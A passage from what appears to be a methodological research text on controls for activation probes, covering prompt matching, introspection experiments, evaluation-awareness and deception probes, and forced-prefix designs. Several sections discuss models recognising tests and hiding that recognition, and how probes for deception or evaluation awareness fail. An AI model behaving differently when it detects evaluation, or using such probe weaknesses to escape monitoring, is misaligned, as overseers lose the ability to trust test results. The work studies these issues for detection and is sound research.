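The two terms differ only in the system prompt. It influences how the model processes the reply through attention, either directly or through the question and earlier reply tokens, which also attend to the system prompt.

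The design therefore rules out the reply's wording, length and format as explanations. But attention may have carried forward only a trace of the word "reckless" from the system prompt, where anyone with the full transcript could read it. Nadaf matched the descriptions for length and recorded the remaining gap, but he acknowledges that the two prompts still differ in content and sometimes in length. He also notes that a difference in activations does not show that the model would act on the description. His evidence about behaviour comes from the steering experiment described in the first section.

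The reply may also fit one prompt better than the other. A model trained to be careful tends to write careful answers under a neutral prompt, and a careful answer doesn't fit a prompt that describes a reckless writer. Part of $\delta$ could reflect that mismatch.

In its simplest form, the context claim is almost impossible to refute. Nikolaou and colleagues found that different prompts practically always give different activations, so any two instructions will produce some difference. To make the claim testable, researchers have to name a particular signal, predict which way it should move, and compare the movement with what other changes of instruction produce.

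Nadaf made such comparisons by repeating the procedure with pairs of prompts about style, such as formal against casual, and with prompts that framed the subject matter differently. In each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), 12 questions and 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors, which he reduced to the four directions that best summarised them. He then measured how far the directions from different domains overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reckless–careful directions scored 0.513, which is 657 times the 0.00078 that random sets of four directions would average.

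That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because any systematic contrast between instructions seems to score hundreds of times chance. The topic prompts scored 0.455, about 580 times chance, and the style prompts scored 0.801. A more informative test is whether the reckless–careful directions lie inside the space of the style directions. Their overlap was 0.182 with the style directions and 0.097 with the topic directions, both below the 0.30 limit Nadaf had set in advance. He concludes that the speaker directions are distinct from style but have a stylistic component, and warns that other prompts could have put the boundary between the two elsewhere.

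These comparisons do not remove the echo, however. The style prompts contain words like "formal" and the speaker prompts contain words like "reckless", so an echo of "reckless" would also fall mostly outside the style directions. A better comparison would mention recklessness without attributing it to the speaker, for example "The previous writer was dismissed for reckless guidance". If the signal on the reply moved just as much after that sentence, it would reflect the mention of recklessness, and the claim about the speaker would fail. The claim would also fail if the signal had the same value after both original prompts, or differed by no more than it does between replays of a single run.

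The same applies to the colleague's two remarks in the example of 397. A researcher could add a third remark, "A colleague has asked whether this number is prime", to test whether the word "prime" alone changes the probe's output.

### Thinking about a word while copying a sentence

The echo is easier to deal with when both instructions contain the critical word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used such a pair to test whether models can control their own activations. The model had to copy a given sentence and write nothing else. One version of the prompt also told it to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while it wrote, and the other told it not to.

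To measure how strongly the activations represented the word, Lindsey first built a vector for it. He prompted the model with "Tell me about aquariums", took the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. He then computed the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations on the copied sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. He used unrelated words as a baseline.

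Every Claude model that Lindsey tested represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and most still represented it somewhat above baseline when told not to. The difference generally appeared in the second half of the layers. In Opus 4.1, the most recent of these models, the representation fell back to baseline by the last layer, so it had little effect on the next token. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had about the same effect as the instruction to think about it.

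Both prompts contain "aquariums", so an echo of the word would affect them equally, unless negation weakens the echo. Lindsey checked this with prompts in which the user says "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums" before or after asking for the sentence. The gap between these was much smaller or absent, so the effect depends on an instruction to the model, not just on whether the word is mentioned positively or negatively.

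The signal is still a response to text in the prefix. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may simply mark some tokens as worth attending to, so that later positions draw on the word more heavily. In that case, the signal would still come from the instruction's text, and only its strength would vary.

Replications in open models have found the same gap, but they also show a weakness in the procedure. The copied sentence must be identical in both conditions, and a model asked to copy it may change it. Gemma 3 27B copied 50 sentences for each of 50 words. When told to think about the word, it changed the sentence in 712 of 2,500 cases, mostly by adding the word. When told not to think about the word, it changed only 4 of 2,500. Those four sentences already contained the forbidden word, and the model replaced it, changing "covered with snow" to "covered with white", for example. Excluding the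 inexact copies restored the text match and left 1,784 pairs, but it plausibly removed the cases in which the instruction had the strongest effect.

Prefilling the sentence avoids the problem because the tokens are then identical. A replication that used prefilling tested 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the word above baseline after "think" and near or slightly above baseline after "don't think". The gap showed no clear trend with model size. Because it appears even in models with less than a billion parameters, a simple attention mechanism is a more likely explanation than sophisticated self-monitoring.

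The work on Gemma 3 27B also included a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the word. The results were nearly the same as for "don't think", so in this model the instruction not to think about a word leaves hardly any trace of it. The apparent size of the "think" effect depended heavily on the measurement method. By cosine similarity, the effect was small compared with the spread among unrelated words. It was much larger with a natural language autoencoder, the method from the previous section that describes activations in words. When a judge scored these descriptions from 0 to 100 for references to the word, the averages were 54 after "think", 1.2 after "don't think" and 0.04 when the prompt never mentioned the word.

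The signal was strongest on tokens such as "the" and "of", where the word could have come next, as "blood" could after "They watched the". Holding the text fixed doesn't control for what the model is inclined to write next. A later section covers controls for that.

The context claim would have failed in this design if similarity on identical sentences had been no higher after "think" than after "don't think", or if it had risen equally for words that neither prompt mentioned. If the user's remark about often thinking of aquariums had produced an equally large gap, the activations would still have varied with the context, but there would have been no reason to describe the effect as control.

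### Matching the span or the entire prefix

In both of these designs, the text matches only over the measured span, where the researcher reads the activations. A reader who sees only that span has to guess which condition it came from, but a reader with the entire prefix can always tell from the instruction, which comes earlier and differs between conditions. A span-matched result can therefore support the context claim, but it can support the beyond-text claim only if the text reader has no access to the instruction.

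The stricter option is to match the entire prefix, from the first token of the system prompt to the position of the activation. The hash should then cover all of those tokens, including the markers between turns, not just the reply. Apart from rounding, the activations can then differ only because of an intervention during the run or different weights.

The first section's argument that $I(Y; A \mid X) = 0$ assumed one fixed model, so it no longer applies when the weights vary. Suppose five models have each learned a different secret word, and a researcher picks one at random and runs it on a fixed text. The text has no information about which word the model learned, so someone reading it can only guess unless they are told which model is running. The activations can have up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information about the word, which is enough to identify it.

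### Differently trained models on the same text

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) set up almost exactly this situation. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model has a secret word that it must not say. For each of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"), they trained two cooperative models, which give hints, and two strict ones, which refuse attempts to extract the word. This gave them 20 fine-tuned models, plus the original.

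In the SAMETEXT condition, the user's message is always "Give me a hint about your secret word." The researchers supply a neutral reply, such as "I understand." or "Okay, got it.", and read the activations over it in a single teacher-forced pass. Every model processes the same tokens, so only the weights differ.

A probe was trained on the average activation over the reply to identify the secret word or recognise the original model. It was right every time at all three layers tested, while guessing would be right about 17% of the time. This settles the weakest form of the context claim, since the activations on fixed text depend on which model computed them, but it does not show that they represent the word.

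The problem is that examples from the same model appeared in both the training and test sets, with about a hundred examples per model. Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in many ways unrelated to the secret word, so the probe could have learned to recognise each of the 20 models and then given the word that went with it. It might have done just as well with a random label for each model, which would be an easy control to run. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this limitation.

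The remedy is to test the probe on models not used to train it. If accuracy then fell to chance, the claim that the activations represent the word would fail. Bersia and Gaintseva partly did this. They trained probes on one combination of game version, training mixture and prompt type, then tested them on the others, and found that the probes could still identify the word across many of these changes. This is better evidence, although models with the same secret word shared much of their training data and may resemble one another for that reason.

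They also used an activation oracle, a kind of verbalizer, that could not have memorised the fine-tuned models because it was trained only on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. This base oracle named the secret word 93% of the time when a cooperative model had just given a hint, but in that case the text itself contains clues. They describe its performance for cooperative models under SAMETEXT as strong too.

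A second measure is less favourable. They looked at a late layer of the oracle and computed where the correct word ranked among all the tokens in the vocabulary, of which there are about 150,000. For the base oracle and the models fine-tuned only on the game, the median ranks were:

| Model and text | book | flag | leaf | moon | wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, its own hint | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
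| Cooperative, neutral reply | 7 | 245 | 5,842 | 193 | 237 |
| Cooperative, unrelated question | 1,411 | 12,400 | 61,700 | 4,015 | 18,900 |
| Strict, neutral reply | 663 | 26,600 | 58,000 | 14,600 | 24,300 |
| Strict, unrelated question | 451 | 4,558 | 42,900 | 1,095 | 14,400 |

The unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?", serve as a floor because the secret word has no bearing on the answer. For cooperative models, the neutral reply gives better ranks than the floor for all five words. The activations therefore hold some accessible information about the word even when the text offers no clue to it, though much less than after a hint. For strict models, the neutral reply gives worse ranks than the floor for all five words, so this measure shows no sign that the base oracle found the secret word, even though the probe identified it in every strict model.

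The ranks also vary greatly between words within each row. "Book" ranks well even on unrelated questions, perhaps because the oracle tends to guess it. A comparison within SAMETEXT would control for this. The researcher would run one neutral reply through the "moon" model and the other four, then check whether the oracle ranks "moon" higher for the "moon" model. If it doesn't, the oracle has not read the word from the activations, however well the probe does.

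### Letting another model choose the words

An experiment cannot hold the words fixed when the behaviour it studies is the model's choice of words. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. In neurofeedback, people see a measurement of their brain activity and learn to change that activity. In the version for language models, the model writes a sentence, receives a score computed from its activations on that sentence, and tries to raise or lower the score on the next turn.

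A model that succeeds might be using some access to its own activations, or it might have learned from the conversation which sentences score well, as an outsider could. To separate these explanations, the team had a second model write the sentences. They teacher-forced each sentence into the first model, the subject, as if the subject had written it, computed the score from the subject's activations and showed the score to the second model. The subject's score for a given sentence in a given conversation does not depend on who wrote it, so the writer's identity can matter only through the choice of words.

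Five open models took every role, each writing for itself and for the other four. The team used 42 scores, most of them designed to have no obvious connection with a sentence's meaning. One group of scores measured how sharply the activations change direction from token to token. The team scaled each score so that a typical sentence got 50 and all but the most extreme 2% of sentences fell within a range of 100 points. Scores can drift as a conversation gets longer, so each session had a counterpart in which the writer saw random numbers instead of real scores. The writer's effect is the difference between the two sessions.

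After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models moved theirs by at most one point. Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, so the 24-point shift is not good evidence that a model can read its own activations and act on them. It would have looked like good evidence without the second writer for comparison.

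Baldelli and colleagues predicted each model's effect on itself from the pairs in which writer and subject were different models. They assumed that an effect is the sum of an overall average, the writer's skill and the subject's responsiveness. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average effect is 6 points, and that one model's effect is 14 points above average as a writer and 2 points above average as a subject. Its predicted effect on itself is 22 points. If the measured effect is 24, the excess is 2 points, and only this excess could be evidence that the model has access to its own activations. In the experiment, none of the five models had an excess significantly above zero.

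This result defeats a claim of privileged access, because the model does no better on itself than an equally skilled outsider does. The large effects can be explained by a writer learning from the scores which words to use. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that Gemma and Qwen were changing how they processed the sentences, whoever wrote them. Such a change should have moved their scores under every writer, but the scores did not move when Mistral-Small-3.2-24B or OLMo-3.1-32B was writing.

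The null result does not rule out an advantage. Only two of the five models moved any scores, so an advantage had little chance of showing up with the other three. The prediction also assumes that the writer's skill and the subject's responsiveness simply add. If a skilled writer gains more from a responsive subject than the sum allows, the prediction for Gemma writing for itself could be too high or too low, depending on how responsive Gemma is.

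## Matching format, length and wording when the texts must differ

The controls in the previous section keep the words the same and change the instruction or the model. This is impossible for some properties, such as whether a prompt is a benchmark question or a request from someone who wants help. The model has only the prompt to distinguish the two, so the prompts must differ. Researchers can still prevent incidental differences, such as length or format, from revealing the label.

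Researchers can match a feature, so that it is the same for both labels, or cross it, so that it varies independently of the label. In the question set described in the first section, most number questions had the answer "yes" and most geography questions had the answer "no". To cross topic with answer, a researcher would collect equal numbers of all four combinations. A probe that only distinguishes the two topics would then be right half the time. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives a small example. A model had to choose option A or B to say whether a text belonged to testing or deployment, and the researchers swapped the options for half the texts in each class so that the letter could not predict the label.

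### Crossing context with format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from messages people sent to chatbots. But benchmark questions have a standard format, often with lettered options, so the probe could succeed by recognising the layout.

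Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual). The usual two of the four cells are evaluation in benchmark format and deployment in casual format. For the first, she used questions from MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). For the second, she used opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT.

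The other two cells put each context in the format usual for the other. For deployment in benchmark format, she had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sort the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrite the suitable ones as benchmark questions. MMLU-style rewrites had to have four options, with no sign of which was correct and no mention of a test. For casual evaluation, she used MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues, and kept only the first turn of each dialogue.

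The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova therefore divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and sampled the same number of messages from each range, which gave 1,076 prompts in each of the two usual cells. She did not match the length of the other two cells, where the rewrites were slightly longer and the MuTual turns were shorter.

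She trained probes on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe learned from the two usual cells only, while the paired probe learned from all four. The table gives the share of prompts in each cell that each probe classified as evaluation, at layer 24:

| Cell | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
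| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The crossed design separates the effects of format and context. For the standard probe, changing the format from casual to benchmark raises the share classified as evaluation by 97 percentage points on average, and changing the context from deployment to evaluation raises it by 2. For the paired probe, the figures are 3 and 96. A formal style alone did not mislead the standard probe. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in an academic tone without a benchmark template, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

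The standard probe's near-perfect score on the usual data is therefore no evidence that it detects anything except format. What the paired probe learned is less clear. Each casual cell came from a single dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise turns from MuTual. In the benchmark cells, it could have learned to tell original questions from DeepSeek-V3's rewrites. Both shortcuts would also have worked on the test prompts, which came from the same sources as the training prompts. The paired probe classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. A probe that had learned to recognise evaluations in general should have identified some of them.

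DeepSeek-V3 sometimes added answers when it rewrote the texts, for instance by filling in an "Answer:" field. With those answers included, the standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed them, it classified 94% to 95% that way, so the added answers had lowered the main result by at least 24 points. A model's habits of phrasing are harder to find than leaked answers, and here they would affect only one cell.

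Passing all four cells through the same rewriter would be safer, because the patterns it introduces would no longer predict the label. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) deals with a related problem, generator bias, by collecting new evaluation transcripts from each model under study instead of reusing another model's. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) crosses the task with its surroundings. It uses a language model to summarise real deployment transcripts into tasks, then runs those tasks in evaluation software. This helps separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the software, although the summarising may leave its own traces in the tasks.

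Devbunova's labels also record where a prompt came from, which the model cannot see. A reader might reasonably mistake a user's question with four lettered options for an exam question. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify the prompts in Devbunova's dataset as evaluation or deployment. Llama 3.1 8B, the model she had probed, correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format and almost none of the deployment prompts in that format. Its AUC for the whole dataset was 0.491, and the best model's was 0.622.

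The standard probe's 94.5% may therefore accurately reflect how this model interprets the rewritten requests. The probe fails to detect where prompts come from, but it may still detect which prompts the model takes to be tests. The paired probe, by contrast, separates the prompts by origin almost perfectly, although the model's own answers do not.

### Pairs that differ in a few words

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work rather than from benchmark questions. They describe the pairs as matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as deployment, with wording such as "You are talking to a real user:", and the other presents it as evaluation, with wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". To get the probe direction at each layer, they subtracted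 the average last-token activation for the evaluation prompts from the average for the deployment prompts.

They tested it on 100 messages from WildChat, another collection of real chats, and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six models, the AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. Format is unlikely to have shaped the direction, given how the pairs were matched. Unlike a standard probe's score, the result therefore supports the claim that whatever separates "evaluator" from "user" in the activations also partly separates one benchmark from ordinary chat.

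But the matching applies only to the text used to build the probe. The test prompts still differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a direction from matched pairs is unlikely to depend on such features, but it might if the model associates evaluators with text that resembles a benchmark. The random directions cannot rule this out, because there is no particular reason to expect them to vary with format. Applying the matched-pair direction to Devbunova's four cells would test this directly. The pairs also name the evaluator outright, so the direction may partly reflect the word itself, as with "reckless" in the previous section.

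For Nemotron, the largest model, the probe's signal also reversed between benchmarks, which should not happen if the signal means "this is a test". The probe's score averaged over all tokens had an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. The direction separated the two sets of prompts, but in the opposite order from the one expected and from the one seen on the mathematics and trivia benchmarks that the team had used to set its threshold.

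A stricter test requires knowing, for each prompt, whether the model took it for an evaluation. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. Ten probes, one of them built by the same 16-pair method, and two other kinds of readout all failed to predict it reliably. A probe can therefore separate two collections of prompts without showing whether the model recognised any particular prompt as an evaluation.

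### Prompt length

Lengthening a prompt changes the activations, whatever the added text says. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied this in few-shot prompting, where solved examples come before the question. The examples usually raise accuracy but sometimes lower it. One explanation is that they push the activations away from the correct answer. If so, the models whose activations move furthest should benefit least.

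Ovcharov measured the movement as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations with and without examples. The prompts with examples were five to eight times as long, so he also replaced the examples with random tokens of the same total length. The difference between the two shifts is his estimate of the effect of the examples' content:

$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \text{shift}_{\text{examples}} - \text{shift}_{\text{random}}.$$

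In Llama 3.3 70B, the examples produced a shift of 0.319 and random text a shift of 0.252, so 79% of the shift did not require real examples. In the other eleven models, this share ranged from 11% to 61%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 40% to 79%, but only three of the twelve models in its table fall in that range.

Ten models gave usable answers when classifying news by topic. Among them, a larger content shift went with a larger benefit from the examples (rank correlation +0.65, p = 0.043), whereas the explanation predicted a negative correlation. The correlation was already positive without the random-text control. Ovcharov reports +0.20 for the raw shift, and the rank correlation calculated from his table is about +0.4. With ten models, the increase from +0.4 to +0.65 with the control could easily be chance.

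Random text is also a crude control, because it differs from real examples in vocabulary and grammar as well as in meaning. Ovcharov suggests shuffled examples and examples with wrong labels as finer controls.

With short texts, researchers can compare pairs of the same length. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests measures of how many propositions a sentence contains this way. On equal-length pairs, a rule-based counter from psycholinguistics scored 0.416, where 0.5 is chance, so it had mostly been measuring length. Probes of sentence embeddings still correlated with the number of propositions after an adjustment for length.

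### The last token and the wording of the instruction

Researchers often read a probe at the last token of the prompt, and a new instruction may change that token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in two formats. One was the bare statement, "The city of Paris is in France." The other was "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:". For simple facts, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular in many layers. But one set of activations came from a full stop and the other from a colon, and the second prompt was longer. The team tested these explanations in turn:

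- They replaced the final colon with a full stop. The direction hardly changed, so the identity of the last token was not the reason.
- They removed "Answer:" and kept the question. The direction was now close to the one for the bare statement, so the question alone does not produce the change.
- They kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence.", with the total number of tokens unchanged. In most layers the direction again differed greatly from the one for the bare statement, though less than it did with a question about correctness.

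Much of the change in direction therefore doesn't depend on asking the model to judge correctness. The controls do support the narrower claim that asking improves how well a probe works on other tasks. When the prompt asked about correctness, a probe trained on sums with two operations separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUC of 0.96. It separated them only weakly when the prompt contained just the statement, and the results were similar when either of the two replacement sentences took the place of the question.

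The wording of a statement can also mislead a probe. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning that it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement. Training on true and false statements, both with and without negation, would make a probe less likely to rely on a signal that reverses with the word "not".

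### The prompts used to train a deception probe

Researchers often train deception probes by contrastive teacher forcing, the method from the previous section. They put the same factual statement after two prompts, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and a version with "deceptive" in place of "honest", and train the probe to tell which prompt preceded the statement. This pair of prompts is one of many that could express the contrast.

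Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, sets of facts, layers and token positions, then tested them on other data. The prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the token positions. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%. The prompt pairs are those used to train the probes, not the scenarios that led the models to lie in the test data.

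Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different prompts capture different kinds of intention. The variance figure cannot establish this, because the prompts would matter just as much if each probe had learned only their wording. The figure also depends on how widely each factor varied, and the team tried only three layers. Better evidence comes from tests in which the scenarios used different wording from the training prompts. For eight of 16 types of deception, the probe trained on that type ranked among the top three. This suggests that the probes learned more than exact words, at least for some types.

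A result from one pair of prompts may therefore not hold for another. On a set of MASK questions about known facts, the probe from the default pair had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while the probe from a pair about lying under pressure had an AUC of 0.697. Researchers making claims about deception in general should write many pairs, train on some and report results on the rest.

### Choosing what to match

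The examples above suggest a procedure for any property that cannot vary without changing the text.

1. List everything a reader could use to guess the label. For questions, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts characters, words, digits, capitalised words and commas, and records whether the question mentions a year or ends with a question mark. For evaluation prompts, the list should also include lettered options, topic, source dataset, the person or model that wrote the text, and the last token.
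2. Match the features that have nothing to do with the property, such as length. Cross any that may be part of it, such as format. Crossing keeps the variation, so the researcher can measure the effect of the feature instead of assuming that it has none. Each cell should include texts from several sources.
3. Train a text-only classifier on the matched set, built as in the section on text readers, and test it on sources that it has not seen. This is impossible if a cell has only one source.
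4. If the classifier still does well, find out which words it relies on. If they are leftovers such as "Answer:", return to the second step. If they express the property itself, the texts cannot support a beyond-text claim against a reader of that strength, and more matching may do harm.

A near-chance score at the third step applies only to the classifier used, so an embedding model is worth trying as well as word counts.

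If researchers cannot remove a cue, they can make it misleading, as XSTest does with alarming words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes a test set of 220 queries whose surface cues point to the wrong abilities for answering them. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B gave the right labels on all three of the study's scales for 60% of the queries, compared with 36% to 39% for text classifiers using word counts, word sequences or sentence embeddings. The probes clearly depended less on the misleading cues than these classifiers did, though a fine-tuned language model might do better than any of the three.

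### When matching removes the property

Matching can go too far. If two prompts were identical, the model could not recognise a test in one and not in the other, but the problem begins well before that point. Over-matching happens when a control equalises the feature that gives rise to the property being studied. For example, a researcher who tried to match primes with other numbers on every result of trial division would find no pairs, because those results determine whether a number is prime.

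Format may play a similar role in evaluation awareness. The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained added § to 99.7% of its replies to MMLU questions and 5.0% of its replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench. It recognised tests mainly by their resemblance to exam questions. Its training partly explains this, but the original model often mentioned the same cues in its reasoning. If researchers rewrote MMLU questions as casual messages, the model might no longer take them for tests. A probe that stopped detecting evaluation would then be correct, but the researchers could wrongly conclude that it had only detected format.

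To guard against this, researchers can measure the property again after matching, without using the probe. In this model, they could count how often § appears. If it appears as often as before but the probe's score has fallen to chance, the probe depended on the matched feature. If § has disappeared as well, the control has removed the property, so the low score is not evidence against the probe. For ordinary models, which lack this sign, researchers can look for a change in behaviour or ask the model whether it thinks the prompt is a test. Asking is the weaker check, because the question changes the prompt and may raise a possibility the model had not considered.

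Another option is to keep the format fixed and vary the property in some other way. When Donnelly and colleagues added a statement to the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation, the share of HarmBench replies with § rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. Because the requests were the same in both conditions, their format can't explain a difference in a probe's output, but the probe could still be responding to the text of the added statement.

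## Forcing the prefix to see what the signal follows

Adding a statement to a text can by itself change a probe's output. Forced-prefix controls, the main test of the persistence claim, measure this effect. Researchers vary the statement's content and check whether the signal changes with it or still matches the answer the model gave without intervention.

### The arms of the experiment

The procedure has six steps:

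1. Let the model answer each question several times with nothing forced, and keep the questions on which it is consistent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, kept a multiple-choice question only if the model chose the same letter in ten runs out of ten.
2. Write a yes-prefix, a no-prefix and a neutral prefix for each question. For 397, these could be "A table of primes includes 397, so it is prime", "17 × 23 = 397, so 397 is not prime" and "In Roman numerals, 397 is CCCXCVII". They should be about equally long, and each kind needs several wordings so that no single phrase decides the result.
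3. Add a replay arm, in which the model processes the exact tokens it wrote in step 1. Apart from rounding, the reading should match the original.
4. End every forced arm with the same closing words, such as "Let me continue.", and read the probe at the final full stop. To compare these arms with the model's own text, add the closing words to a second copy of the replay.
5. Freeze the probe before running any forced text. Its coefficients, layer and threshold should come from other questions.
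6. Let the model finish its reply in every arm, and record the answer.

If researchers refit the probe on the forced texts, it can learn any difference between the arms. They would then be testing a different probe from the one in the original claim.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes arms that support the model's own answer and arms that oppose it. The researchers record which of two options a model prefers, then insert text favouring one or the other into the model's reasoning, its direct reply or an earlier round of the conversation. In one case, Claude Opus had chosen a ceramic mug over a glass tumbler, and the inserted reasoning also favoured the mug. The model chose the mug again, but it could have been following either its own preference or the inserted text. Only the opposing arm, where the preference and the text favour different options, can show which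 one the model followed.

The neutral arm is hard to write because the filler can itself change the model's answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) took worked solutions to school mathematics problems and replaced the line that stated the answer with a filler sentence. After the first filler, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B gave its answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. A blander sentence, "The calculation above gives the result.", removed most of the sign errors, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was present. A researcher who had tried only the first filler might have attributed the sign errors to the missing answer line.

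The first step also fails for some questions, because the model has no answer yet for a prefix to contradict. Given only the question, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 6% of Garcia's problems. When Garcia stopped the model's own reasoning and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% at the end. For such problems, the forced statement has to come once the model can give its answer, rather than straight after the question.

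### Separating the prefix from the model's own answer

The following figures are invented. A positive reading means that the probe predicts "yes", and each cell is an average over many questions.

| Model's own answer | After a yes-prefix | After a no-prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2 | −1 |
| No | +1 | −2 |

The prefix effect is the average change in the reading when the prefix switches from "no" to "yes" and the own answer stays the same:

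$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2-(-1)) + (1-(-2))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(3+3) = 3.$$

The own-answer effect is the average difference between the rows when the prefix stays the same:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2-1) + (-1-(-2))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+1) = 1.$$

With a threshold of zero, this probe outputs "yes" after every yes-prefix and "no" after every no-prefix, whatever the model had answered before. The model's own answer shifts the probe's reading, but never enough to change its output.

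A model usually writes reasoning that supports its own answer, so a researcher who collects only ordinary transcripts sees just the top left and bottom right cells, +2 and −2. The text accounts for 3 of the 4 points between them, but the researcher could mistake the whole gap for a strong signal of the model's own answer.

The neutral arm shows how much of the model's own answer was present before any statement contradicted it. If the own-answer gap is 1 after both neutral and forced text, the forced statements add to the own-answer signal without displacing it. If the gap is 3 after neutral text and 1 after forced text, the statements have displaced most of that signal. The forced arms alone would give the same table in both cases.

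### Two models with opposite answers

The own-answer effect of 1 may come from the questions' topics rather than the model's answers. The two rows contain different questions, because the model answers "yes" to those in one row and "no" to those in the other. If topic correlates with answer, as in the earlier example of primes and geography, a probe that responds slightly to topic will produce the same gap. Forcing the prefix doesn't rule this out, because the question comes before the prefix in every arm.

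A second model can separate the two explanations if it disagrees with the first. Suppose model A says that 397 is prime and 391 is not, and model B says the reverse. Both process the same questions and the same forced prefixes, token for token. Let $r_{A,397}$ be model A's average reading on 397 over the yes- and no-prefixes, and so on. The own-answer effect is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{A,397} - r_{A,391}) - (r_{B,397} - r_{B,391})\big].$$

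The formula cancels any shift in the readings that a question causes equally in both models, or that a model causes equally on both questions. In the invented table, model A's averages would be +0.5 on 397 and −0.5 on 391. If model B has the same averages, the formula gives 0, and the apparent own-answer effect came from the questions. If model B's averages are instead −0.5 on 397 and +0.5 on 391, the formula gives 1, and the questions alone cannot explain the effect.

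The remaining effect depends on the weights, but it may not reflect the model's answer. For example, a model fine-tuned to call 391 prime may respond to 391 as a familiar number. This is less likely if the test uses many questions on which the models disagree without having been trained to, although such questions tend to be hard. The two models' readings must also be on a common scale, which is simplest when both models are fine-tuned from the same original and share a probe.

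### When the model adopts the forced answer

A large prefix effect is hard to interpret without the answers from step 6. If the model outputs "no" after the no-prefix, a probe that also switched to "no" has correctly predicted what the model would do, even though the signal did not persist.

Garcia measured how often this happens. His study contains no probes, only the answers that models give after reading a worked solution. He crossed the reasoning in the solution with its last line, which stated the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers, from 300 problems per row for the smaller model and 150 for the larger:

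| Reasoning | Last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

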